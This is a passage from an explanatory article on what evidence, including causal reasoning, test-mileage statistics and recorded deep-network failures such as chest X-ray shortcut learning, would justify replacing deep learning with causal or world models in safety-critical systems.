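# What Evidence Would Justify Replacing Deep Learning with Causal or World Models in High-Stakes Systems

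## What would be replaced, and by what

Deep learning uses many-layered neural networks whose behaviour is learned from data instead of programmed as rules. Such networks recognise images, transcribe speech, produce text and steer vehicles. Some researchers and policy writers consider them too unreliable for medicine, transport, infrastructure and weapons, where an error can kill. They recommend systems built on causal models, which represent the causes and effects among variables, or on world models, which predict how a system's surroundings will change when it acts.

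A deep network's failure at a task is a reason to replace it only if an alternative would have done the same task better. The case for replacement therefore depends largely on the alternative. Some proposals would remove neural networks altogether, while others, including one with a billion dollars in funding, would build new ones.

### How a deep network learns

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. A neural network arranges neurons in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. A deep network has many layers between its input and output, rather than the single layer of a shallow network.

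Training sets the weights. Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, a policy report for the New Lines Institute in Washington, gives the example of a language model that must guess the missing last word of "The dog chased the". If the network's guess is "tree" and the text has "car", the training procedure shifts the weights slightly, so that "car" becomes more probable after those words. It repeats this across the whole body of text. In general terms, with inputs xᵢ, right answers yᵢ and weights θ, training looks for the weights that minimise the average error over n examples,

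(1/n) Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f_θ(x) is the network's output and L measures how far it lies from the right answer. Engineers then usually fix the weights and run the network on new inputs.

That formula measures error only on the training examples, so training can favor any pattern that lowers this error, whatever the reason the pattern holds. This allows two problems, distribution shift and shortcuts. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which engineers trained a model and those in which people use it, as when a driving model trained on dry roads is used in snow. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not where the model is used. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed, with a portable machine that leaves a small mark on each image. A network can predict severe illness from the mark, do well on images from that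 hospital, and fail at the next one. A test on held-back images from the first hospital would not reveal the problem, because the mark predicts illness in those images too. Simple statistical models can also learn shortcuts, so a shortcut in a deep network is not automatically a reason to switch to a different kind of learner.

A high-stakes system is one whose errors can kill, injure or seriously harm people. Carchidi uses the engineers' term "safety-critical", which also covers environmental damage. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) extends the concern to parole and bail. It cites people wrongly denied parole and a pollution model that rated dangerous air as safe to breathe. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) traces part of the problem to the field's origins in low-stakes decisions such as handwriting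 recognition and online advertising, where an occasional mistake does little harm. In a high-stakes decision, even one false alarm or miss can be unacceptable.

### Causal models and three kinds of question

A causal model predicts what happens when someone deliberately changes one of its variables. Take an invented hospital and three variables: how ill a patient is on arrival, whether doctors give a certain drug, and whether the patient dies. Doctors keep the drug mainly for the very ill, and the very ill die more often, so severity influences both of the other variables. The drug also influences death. Drawn as arrows, the model is severity → drug, severity → death, drug → death. Suppose the records of 1,000 patients look like this:

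| | Received the drug | Did not receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 5 of 100 died (5%) | 40 of 400 died (10%) |
| Severe illness | 160 of 400 died (40%) | 50 of 100 died (50%) |
| All patients | 165 of 500 died (33%) | 90 of 500 died (18%) |

The bottom line shows the association between the drug and death. Patients who received the drug died more often, so an insurer who knows only that a stranger took it should expect the higher death rate.

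A doctor who must decide whether to prescribe has a different question: what happens if we act? In each row the drug lowers the death rate. The totals point the other way because most of the treated patients were severe cases to begin with. To predict the result of giving the drug to everyone, the causal model calls for the death rate in each row, weighted by how common that severity is in the whole hospital:

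P(death | do(drug)) = 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 22.5 per cent.

The "do" is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for an action, as distinct from an observation. The same calculation for giving the drug to nobody comes to 30 per cent, so the drug would save 75 lives in every 1,000. A randomised trial gets this answer by using a coin toss to decide who receives the drug, so that severity doesn't affect the choice.

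The table does not show whether a severely ill patient who took the drug and died would have lived without it. Among severely ill patients, 40 in 100 die with the drug and 50 in 100 die without it. The drug could be saving 10 patients in every 100 and harming none, in which case this patient would have died anyway. It could also be saving 50 and killing 40, in which case the drug killed this patient. Even a perfect trial could not distinguish between these possibilities without further assumptions about how the drug works in the body.

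The arrows come from medical knowledge, not from the table, and a causal model with a wrong arrow gives a wrong answer with no warning. If the doctors had handed out the drug at random and nurses had recorded severity a day later, the table could look exactly the same. But the drug would then have made patients sicker, and the right estimate of its effect would be the difference in the bottom line, which is 15 extra deaths per 100 patients.

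A deep network that takes severity and the drug as inputs can learn the four death rates, but its training gives no reason to average them one way rather than another. If the records leave out severity, the network will take the shortcut of using the prescription as a sign of severe illness. At a second hospital with the same mix of patients but a policy of giving everyone the drug, that network would predict a death rate of 33 per cent, when the true rate is 22.5 per cent.

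### World models, engineered and learned

A world model is a rule for getting from one moment to the next:

s(t+1) ~ p(s(t+1) | s(t), a(t)).

Here s(t) is the state of the surroundings at time t, and a(t) is the system's action. The symbol ~ means that the next state is drawn from a probability distribution, since the same action in the same state can have different results. For an insulin pump, the state might include the patient's blood glucose and the insulin still active in the body, and the action would be the next dose. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists three properties that separate a world model from an ordinary predictor. A world model's predictions depend on the chosen action, it can predict many steps ahead by taking its own predictions as input, and its output is used to make a decision. The term is also used more loosely, and the computer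 scientist Fei-Fei Li calls it one of the "most overloaded terms in AI today" (ABC News, *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI*, 2026).

The most common way to use a world model is for planning. A planner proposes several sequences of actions, runs each through the model, and scores the predicted outcomes. It carries out the first action of the best sequence, observes the result, and repeats the process. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two further uses. Engineers can train a decision rule on simulated experience from the model, or they can use the model only to test a system that makes its decisions by other means. The distinction matters to anyone who hopes to inspect the model for safety, because a decision rule trained on simulated experience may never use the model again in service but can still retain the model's mistakes.

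Engineered world models, such as an aircraft's equations of motion, are written by hand from physics, physiology or rules, while learned world models are fitted to training data. Wang and colleagues point out that the two rest on different assumptions. A physics simulator can come with explicit conditions of validity, so an engineer can check whether a planned manoeuvre meets them. A learned simulator's reliability depends on how well its data cover the situation and how far it generalises beyond them, and an engineer can't determine either by inspecting the model.

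World models and causal models overlap because both concern what follows from an action, but including an action a(t) in the formula does not make the prediction causal. A world model trained on the invented hospital's records, with the drug as the action and severity left out of the state, will predict death rates of 33 per cent with the drug and 18 per cent without it. A planner that relied on these predictions would withhold a treatment that saves lives.

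### Most learned world models are deep networks

Most world models are applications of deep learning, although much of the public argument treats the two as rivals. Zidan and colleagues describe a typical learned world model as having an encoder, which compresses camera images or other sensor readings into a short list of numbers, and a dynamics model, which predicts how those numbers change after an action. In an influential 2018 design by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, one neural network reduced each 64-by-64-pixel image to 32 numbers and a second predicted what came next. Newer designs use transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, or diffusion models, the type behind image generators. World Labs describes its *Atlas* (2026), which generates and reconstructs three-dimensional scenes, as an "autoregressive diffusion transformer", which is both. One exception is PILCO, an older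 control method that learned its dynamics with Gaussian processes, a statistical technique without layers.

Adopting a learned world model therefore usually means keeping deep learning but giving the network a different task. The network learns which state follows an action rather than which answer goes with an input, and a planner may then use its predictions to choose what the system does. Zidan and colleagues report that such systems often need less real-world experience than systems that learn behaviour directly, and that engineers can give the same model a new goal without starting over. Engineers can also inspect the futures the model predicts.

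A learned world model is still trained to minimise error on recorded examples, so it remains as susceptible to distribution shift and shortcuts. It also accumulates small errors when it predicts many steps ahead, and a planner that searches for the best predicted outcome tends to choose actions about which the model is too optimistic. Systems that learn behaviour directly avoid that failure because they make no multi-step predictions. Replacing a deep network with an engineered world model, by contrast, means giving up deep learning for that part of the system.

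### The proposals

Rudin argues that designers should use interpretable models from the start. A black box, as Rudin defines it, is a function that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that its owner keeps secret, and deep networks are usually the first kind. Many researchers respond by training a second model to explain the first. Rudin objects that the explanation must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the black box, the black box would be unnecessary. An interpretable model has a restricted form that people can read, such as a short list of rules or a formula in which risk can only rise with age. The restrictions can include causal or physical knowledge.

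Rudin calls the idea that readable models must be less accurate a myth, at least for data that come as a table of meaningful quantities. In work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from reading the models, finding faults in the data and correcting them. Rudin also cites COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict re-arrest from more than 130 factors. A three-rule model using only age and the number of past crimes was equally accurate. This is good evidence against needless complexity, but it is weak evidence about deep networks, because COMPAS is a black box due to its owner's secrecy. Rudin also grants that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, where interpretability is much harder to define. A readable model is also not necessarily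 causal. It might well use the prescription in the invented hospital as a sign of danger, but a doctor who read the rule could notice the error.

The case for causal models comes mainly from Pearl, who divides questions into the three kinds above and holds that data cannot answer the second and third without causal assumptions. *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) applies this point to driving. A predictive model may learn that collisions correlate with poor visibility, but a safety engineer needs to know how risk changes when visibility drops or a sensor degrades. Zou therefore wants world models used in safety arguments to have an explicit causal structure. Pearl's methods require a list of variables, however, and a camera supplies only pixels. The machine-learning researcher Bernhard Schölkopf addresses this problem through causal representation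 learning, which aims to have networks find the causal variables in raw data. If the mechanisms linking these variables are separate, as Schölkopf hopes, the others should remain usable when one changes. This approach would mostly improve deep networks rather than replace them.

Yann LeCun, who developed the convolutional neural network in the late 1980s, is the best-known advocate of learned world models. He criticizes large language models, not deep learning as a whole. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his argument that these models handle sequences of symbols well but will not lead to real intelligence. His company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), describes its method as learning abstract representations of sensor data, ignoring unpredictable details, and predicting those representations instead of pixels. The company says a system could then plan its actions "subject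 to safety guardrails". It intends to work in industrial process control, automation, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare.

AMI raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Oreskovic's *Meta’s ex AI boss is convinced his former employer is betting on* (2026). It then had about a dozen employees, with Alexandre LeBrun as chief executive and LeCun as executive chair. LeBrun previously ran Nabla, which makes software for clinicians and has first access to AMI's models under an exclusive partnership, according to HLTH's *AMI and Nabla Advance ‘World Models’ to Power Agentic Healthcare AI* (2026).

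In an interview quoted in VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world*, LeCun says such systems are controllable because people give them goals and "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish ..." But the construction ensures only that the planner picks actions the model predicts will reach the goal. Whether those actions do reach it, and what else they cause, depends on whether the model is right.

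Carchidi favours neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic systems, in which people write down knowledge as rules or logical statements. Symbolic systems can guarantee correct and repeatable output within a narrow domain but fail outside it. The hope is to combine those guarantees with the flexibility of neural networks, which offer none of their own. Carchidi asks the US government to coordinate $1.5 billion of research on such hybrids for safety-critical uses over five years, starting with $200 million in the first year. The National Science Foundation would spend a further $80–100 million on an institute for one application, and working groups would develop ways to measure whether the results are reliable. Although Carchidi's report concludes by calling for an end to the "deep learning revolution", the money would come on top of existing research and would require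 no significant shift away from it. Carchidi calls neuro-symbolic AI a long shot and presents the spending as a hedge.

The most direct comparison in Carchidi's report comes from researchers at Arizona State University, who in 2024 tested OpenAI's o1-preview and Fast Downward, a symbolic planner, on block-stacking puzzles. The language model solved 97.8 per cent of the standard puzzles but only 23.63 per cent of those that needed at least 20 steps, while Fast Downward solved them all. o1-preview is long out of date, and the test compared a network with a purely symbolic program in a toy world whose rules people can write out in full, so it shows little about a hybrid in a hospital or on a road. Carchidi also cites a 2025 National Academies report, which describes the gap between 95 per cent reliability (one error in twenty) and 99.99999999 per cent (one in ten billion) as "essentially impossible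 to bridge through statistical learning alone". If that is right, learned world models face the same barrier.

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and others also proposed joining a world model to a verifier, a program that uses a proof to check whether an action meets a written safety specification. The component that suggests actions could still be a deep network.

### The case for keeping deep networks

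The opposing view is that deep networks should stay, with better engineering around them. Its supporters say developers should test a network in the conditions where it will be used, limit where it may operate, monitor its performance in service, and add a runtime guard, which is a simpler, checkable component that overrides the network when its output would break a safety rule. They argue that every complex machine contains parts that fail, and that engineers have long built safe systems from such parts. Some tasks also have no hand-written model to switch to, because nobody has an equation for what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image.

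Carchidi answers two versions of this argument. The first is that engineers can accept errors and wall the network off. Carchidi replies that an error-prone part endangers everything connected to it, and that a network so isolated that its output no longer matters is hardly worth having. Guards do not quite fit that dilemma, because a guard lets the network act freely until it comes close to breaking a rule. Engineers would need to measure how much this reduces the network's usefulness. A neuro-symbolic system also contains a network and would face the same difficulty. The second version is that deep networks are improving quickly enough to meet the standard in time, and that money should not go to an unproven rival. Carchidi replies that a modest hedge takes little away from deep learning. That is a reasonable case for research, but a hospital or railway that must choose a system now would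 need a much stronger one.

### Three senses of "replacement"

Replacement can mean removing a whole system, as when a court drops a risk tool and adopts a list of three rules. It can also mean exchanging one component. A car might keep the network that interprets its camera images but replace its learned model of braking with an engineered one. Or it can mean adding a causal or physical model to check or correct the output of a network that stays in use. This addition replaces only the practice of relying on the network alone.

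| Proposal | Usual sense of replacement | Does a deep network remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable models (Rudin) | Whole system | Usually not |
| Causal models with expert-drawn arrows (Pearl) | Whole system or one component | Not necessarily |
| Causal representation learning (Schölkopf) | One component | Yes |
| Learned world models (AMI Labs) | Whole system or one component | Yes, with a different task |
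| Neuro-symbolic hybrids (Carchidi) | One component or an addition | Yes |
| World model with a verifier (Dalrymple, Bengio) | Addition | Usually |
| Testing, guards and monitoring | Addition, if anything | Yes |

Each sense of replacement calls for its own evidence. Replacing a whole system requires a matched comparison, in which the old and new systems run on the same task with the same data, budget and measure of success. A new component has to be tested within the complete system, because a better score on its own test does not show that the system will improve. Wang and colleagues describe a robot approaching a partly hidden obstacle. If the robot's internal state loses track of the obstacle, the world model predicts a clear path, the planner chooses it, and the robot may not have time to stop. A more accurate model of motion would not prevent this, because the error arises earlier.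 Justifying an addition requires counting both the harmful outputs it stops and the good ones it blocks by mistake.

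## How much testing a claim of greater safety requires

In a matched comparison of two high-stakes systems, the failure count for each is usually small. Cars and aircraft rarely kill anyone in a given hour of use, so a dangerous system and a safe one can have identical records for a long time. The necessary length of a test depends on how rare the failure is, how large a difference the tester hopes to detect, and how much risk of error the tester will accept. Statisticians call the amount of testing "exposure" and measure it in miles driven, hours flown or patients treated.

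### A record without failures

Suppose a car has a probability p of a fatal failure on each mile, and that what happens on one mile does not affect the next. Its chance of completing n miles without such a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is very close to e^(−pn). An assessor wants a test so long that a car with failure rate p would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 gives

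n = ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p.

If the car completes n miles without a failure, the assessor can claim with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below p. Here, 95 per cent confidence means that a car with a rate of p or higher would pass the test at most one time in twenty. The probability that this car's rate is below p may not be 95 per cent, because it also depends on how likely such a rate was before the test.

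In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the formula to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. An autonomous fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to support the claim that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

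Aviation has far stricter targets. A common requirement for critical equipment in civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider this target reasonable in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 340 years with 1,000 aircraft flying continuously.

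More modest claims are feasible to test. For example, about 30,000 representative emergencies without a failure would be enough to support a claim that a runtime guard fails no more than once in 10,000 emergencies.

### Comparing two systems

A failure-free record shows only that a system's failure rate is below a fixed limit. Justifying a replacement takes much more testing, because testers have to show that the new system fails less often than the old one.

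Let the old system fail at rate λ and the new one at 0.8λ, a 20 per cent improvement, and run each for n miles. If failures occur independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. The two observed rates then have variances of λ/n and 0.8λ/n, and the difference between them has a variance of 1.8λ/n. The usual standard allows a 5 per cent chance of announcing a difference between equal systems, so the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard deviations. Testers also want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement, known as 80 per cent power, which adds another 0.84 standard deviations. Therefore

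0.2λ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(1.8λ/n), which gives n ≈ 353/λ for each system.

By the end of such a test, the old system would have failed about 353 times and the new one about 283 times. If each failure is a death, more than 600 people would die during the test.

The American traffic death rate in 2025 was 1.10 per 100 million miles, according to TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026), which draws on federal data. At that rate, each system would need 32 billion miles, which would take 10,000 cars almost 15 years of nonstop driving at 25 miles per hour. In *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) gives an early estimate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026. That rate would raise the requirement to 35 billion miles, because it takes more driving to show an improvement over a safer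 system.

Injuries are much more common than deaths. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) estimates that there were 1,676,700 non-fatal injury crashes over 3.29 trillion miles, or 51 per 100 million miles. That figure counts a collision between two cars once, whereas a fleet operator counts every crash that any of its cars is in. The right benchmark for a fleet is therefore the number of vehicles in those crashes. The National Safety Council (NSC) gives NHTSA's count as 3,074,500, or 93 per 100 million miles. Against the lower figure, a fleet of average drivers would appear almost twice as dangerous as other traffic. The same correction for fatal crashes reduces the 32 billion miles to about 21 billion.

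If the new system's rate is lower by a fraction r, the general formula is n = 7.85(2 − r)/(r²λ). The exposure falls quickly as the improvement grows:

| True reduction in failure rate | Exposure per system | Miles per system, counting deaths | Miles per system, counting vehicles in injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,491/λ | 136 billion | 1.6 billion |
| 20% | 353/λ | 32 billion | 378 million |
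| 50% | 47/λ | 4.3 billion | 50 million |

Kalra and Paddock arrived at a smaller number, 11 billion miles, for a 20 per cent reduction in deaths. They treated the human death rate as a known constant, so only the autonomous fleet had to drive, and they tested only for improvement. They called this a best case because human driving changes from year to year and many crashes go unreported. It is even less realistic when the old system is a deep network, since there are no national statistics on its failures. But if the old system has been in service long enough for its failure rate to be well established, the new one needs only about 157/λ, less than half as much.

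### The limits of testing at ultra-high reliability

Two papers from 1993 explain why software engineers cannot establish by testing that a program's failure rate is as low as one in a billion hours. In one, Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer with no prior opinion of a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing. For this observer, the probability that the program will run for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). This equals one half when t = t₀, so the observer must see a billion hours without failure to have even odds of a billion more.

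In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli examined whether engineers could shorten testing by fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. They extended that trend to aviation's standard and found that engineers would have to remove 23 faults, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to appear. Engineers find the frequent faults first, so each later fix takes longer to reach and improves the program less.

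The other shortcut is redundancy. If three separately written programs vote on each decision, and each fails independently once in a million runs, two or more should fail together about three times in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and found far more joint failures than it predicts. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others for all programmers to handle correctly.

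The same reasoning applies to hybrid systems. Suppose a deep network misses one hazard in 1,000 and a causal model that checks it also misses one in 1,000. If their misses are independent, the pair will miss only one hazard in a million. But fog might make both miss the same hazard, so without evidence of independence, the pair could miss as many as one in 1,000.

Butler and Finelli also concluded that experiments can show which design method produces fewer failures only where failures are common enough to count, and they put the practical limit at about one failure in ten million hours. A method that does better at higher failure rates could still do worse at lower ones. If a causal model has an error rate of 3 per cent on a benchmark where a deep network's is 5 per cent, the result is evidence about systems that fail often, and using it to support a claim about one failure in a billion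 hours requires extrapolation.

Computers have since become fast enough to simulate enormous numbers of tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that this has moved the limits and note that they never proposed a fixed limit. But as the statistical uncertainty shrinks, the main doubt becomes whether the simulator is realistic and correctly distinguishes right behaviour from wrong. Engineers who use a learned world model as the simulator have to validate that model first.

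### How prior evidence can shorten a test

Engineers usually know something about a system before its road test, from its design, closed-track tests or similar products. Bayesian statistics combines this knowledge with test results, but it normally requires a full prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few assessors could defend one. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement of belief. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is smaller than 10⁻³". The assessor then considers every prior distribution that fits the statement and uses the one least favourable to the safety claim.

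A simple case shows how much this can save. The claim is that the failure rate is no higher than p, and the assessor starts out 80 per cent confident that it is no higher than p/10. The least favourable distribution puts the 80 per cent exactly at p/10 and the other 20 per cent just above p. After n miles without a failure, confidence in the claim is

0.8e^(−pn/10) / (0.8e^(−pn/10) + 0.2e^(−pn)),

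which reaches 95 per cent at n = 1.73/p. For the RAND death rate, the test shrinks from 275 million miles to 159 million. An assessor who was 90 per cent confident at the start would need 76 million miles, and one who was only 50 per cent confident would need 300 million, more than the classical formula requires. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that the method could make road testing feasible where confidence is already fairly high. Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, likewise see its main value in designs that give strong reasons to expect safety before the first mile.

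The method is conservative only about what the assessor does not specify. If the initial 80 per cent is too high, the result will be too optimistic. The calculation above also stops working after a single failure, because the assessor's statement is compatible with a system that never fails. The least favourable distribution would then put the whole 80 per cent on a failure rate of zero, which the failure has ruled out. To continue, the assessor must add an assumption, such as a minimum failure rate for any real system.

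Standard calculations also assume that test results are independent. A car that misreads an unusual junction will probably misread it again the next day, so its failures may come in clusters. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended the method to cases where one failure changes the chance of the next. Salako and Muhammad (2026) examined a different problem, poor records, in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. They studied classifiers such as a monitor that decides when to override a car's planned manoeuvre. If the log records the monitor's mistakes without distinguishing missed dangers from false alarms, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to use the data cautiously.

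### Accepting a system that is no worse

Some buyers only need the new system to be as safe as the old one. A hospital, for example, might prefer a model its doctors can interpret, as long as it harms no more patients. No finite test can prove that two failure rates are equal, so statisticians test for non-inferiority. They set a margin in advance and test whether the new system's failure rate exceeds the old one's by no more than that margin.

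Kalra and Paddock suggest that a non-inferiority test could reduce the mileage if people expect autonomous cars to be better than human drivers but would accept them if they were slightly worse. Suppose the test allows the new system's rate to exceed the existing rate, λ, by up to 0.2λ, and the new system is in fact 20 per cent better. Its true rate is then 0.4λ below the limit, whereas in a one-sided test of superiority it would be only 0.2λ below. The non-inferiority test therefore needs a quarter of the exposure, about 70/λ per system instead of 278/λ, which for deaths is 6 billion miles. If the two systems are in fact equally safe, it needs 309/λ, or 28 billion miles, and no longer reduces the mileage.

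A wider margin requires less testing but tolerates more harm. Across all American traffic, a margin of 20 per cent would permit about 7,300 additional deaths a year. Small margins can also add up over several replacements. If each of three successive systems is 10 per cent worse than the last, the final one fails about 33 per cent more often than the original. The margin therefore has to be based on a judgement, made before anyone has seen the results, of what the new system's other advantages are worth.

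### Counting something more common

Testers also need less exposure if they count a proxy, a more frequent event that is supposed to predict the serious one. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (2016), a response to the RAND report, the safety engineer Peter Bishop proposed counting crashes instead of deaths. He reasoned that seat belts and air bags would still protect people in a driverless car, and that about a million miles would be enough to compare its crash rate with that of human drivers.

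The proposal assumes that about the same share of crashes will be fatal whoever is driving. A new system could break that assumption by avoiding most low-speed collisions but occasionally failing to brake at all. If there were half as many crashes but each was three times as likely to be fatal, deaths would rise by 50 per cent while the proxy showed a large improvement.

Near misses are even more common, but further removed from the harm. To validate them as a proxy, researchers would have to show across many systems that those with fewer near misses also have fewer injuries. A correlation within one fleet would not be enough, because it might reflect only that busy roads produce more of both. A proxy validated on deep networks also might not hold for a planner that uses a world model, since the two may fail in different ways. Such a planner might choose its actions using a score that penalises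 short distances to other cars. It would then do well on a near-miss count based on distance, even if its model wrongly predicted where the other cars would go.

### Why a changed system needs new evidence

Developers update their software constantly, and a safety record applies only to the version that produced it. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a system, so even a repair that removes a known fault could leave the program more dangerous. Evidence that this has not happened comes mainly from running the new version for a long time. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation, so a short trial would miss many of them.

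To combine evidence from several versions, Zhao and colleagues fitted reliability growth models, which extrapolate from a history of failures and repairs, to data on human driver takeovers from 51 months of Waymo's public road tests. They recommend such models to help plan tests. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* explains that an upward trend is not enough for a safety claim because reliability can still fall from one version to the next, so each version needs some road testing of its own.

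An assessor can count part of the old system's record as evidence for the new one by justifying an assumption that the change did not make the system less safe. Salako and Muhammad describe recent Bayesian methods for doing this, and a related policy of staged deployment, in which a small fleet's safe operation supports a limited prediction before the operator expands the fleet. Both are easier to defend for a software update than for a switch from a deep network to a causal model, because the switch replaces the entire part that makes the decisions. A failure rate also applies only to a particular environment, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a rate measured in one environment into a rate for another.

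### Which limits depend on the kind of model

The formulas for exposure use only failure rates and miles, so a causal model or world model with no track record needs the same 275 million miles as a deep network with no track record. The problems of joint failures, unvalidated proxies and extrapolation from frequent failures to rare ones also apply to all three. In 1993 some engineers proposed avoiding the software problem by building the same functions in hardware. Littlewood and Strigini replied that the difficulty came from design faults in complex systems, and that hardware of equal complexity would be just as hard to validate. Their argument also applies to a causal model with thousands of variables.

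Some systems can have stronger evidence than others before testing begins. Engineers can check an engineered world model against known physics, and doctors can read a short list of rules. If such checks raised an assessor's initial confidence from 80 to 90 per cent in the example above, they would reduce the testing needed by about 80 million miles. The success of similar systems elsewhere adds only limited confidence. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a method that has succeeded in all of n earlier projects has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding in the next, for an observer with no other information. After ten successes in ten projects, the next would have a one-in-twelve chance of failure.

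Models made of separate parts may also need less retesting after an update. Retraining a deep network, including most learned world models, can change all its weights at once. An engineer who corrects one equation in a causal or physical model can point to the equations that stayed the same. This is a reason to count some of the old model's record toward the new one, provided the interactions among the parts are simple enough to understand.

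The size of the improvement matters more than either of these advantages. If a causal or world model halved the rate of involvement in injury crashes, a trial of about 50 million miles per system would probably detect it. Detecting a 10 per cent reduction would take more than thirty times as many miles.

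## Recorded failures of deep networks, and what caused them

Hardly anyone has run trials as large as these calculations require, so the case against deep networks rests largely on recorded failures. A failure may come from the network, its data, the outcome that developers chose to predict, or the way an organisation used the results. The distinction matters because a causal model fitted to the same data to predict the same badly chosen outcome might fail in the same way. Carchidi similarly distinguishes how developers build a model, where they deploy it and how an organisation adapts to it, and argues that organisations have carried most of the burden since about 2023.

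### The arguments against deep networks

Rudin objects to black boxes because people cannot easily find the mistakes in a model they cannot read. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* gives the example of a pollution model that rated dangerous air as safe. Google used this proprietary model, made by an outside company, in place of the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index during California's 2018 wildfires. The paper also questions whether any high-stakes decision needs a black box.

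Landgrebe (2022), in *Certifiable AI*, argues that nobody can explain a deep network, in the sense of giving a causal account of how an input produces an output. Maxwell's equations give such an account of electromagnetic fields with a handful of variables, but a network with billions of parameters has none that a person could follow. The usual substitutes, such as heat maps of the influential parts of an image, give only a partial impression, though they can still expose errors. One group used them to discover that a classifier recognised horses by a caption printed on the photographs, and that it called a car a horse when the same caption appeared on the car's picture.

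Landgrebe proposes making AI systems certifiable by building them as chains of components with deterministic final steps, which engineers can test against a written specification. In one example, a neural network in an electricity company's chatbot translates a customer's sentence into a logical formula. A theorem prover checks whether the formula amounts to a request to cancel a contract, and a rules engine acts on the result. This design keeps learned components where they are useful, but a deterministic last step makes their errors repeatable without removing them. If the network mistranslates "don't cancel my contract" as a request to cancel, the prover will confirm the request and the rules engine will act on it.

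In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings (2025) objects to using generative AI (networks that produce text, images or sound) in weapons and in every other safety-critical system. Such networks produce made-up facts, known as hallucinations, and can give different answers to the same question. Cummings also thinks they reached the market too fast. Military drones had 30 years of military research before deployment, self-driving cars had four, and generative AI had none. The proposed ban would last until researchers can predict when a model will hallucinate and developers have realistic test ranges.

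A neural network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same input, apart from small rounding differences, although Cummings describes neural networks in general as giving a different output on every run. Chatbots' answers to the same question vary mainly because their software picks each word partly at random. Developers can switch that off, but the answer could still be wrong, and it could still change when someone rewords the question.

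*AI and World Models* (Worden, 2026) makes the most general argument, that no amount of testing can justify confidence in a large network because engineers have no theory that would extend the results to untested cases. Worden imagines a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up the answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. The program passes 120 tests, but each entry in the table is a separate fact, so the passes don't guarantee anything about the other entries. People trust a pocket calculator because engineers can prove that its method works for every pair of numbers. Engineers test the calculator to check the theory behind that proof. Worden thinks a network's billions of weights are like the table, since the only way to find out what they will do with an input is to run the network on it. Further training can raise the average score but cannot make the theory any simpler.

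### X-ray models that learned the hospital

Some of the best-documented failures involve chest X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a 121-layer network on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and tested it on new images. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network scores a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

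| Trained on images from | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

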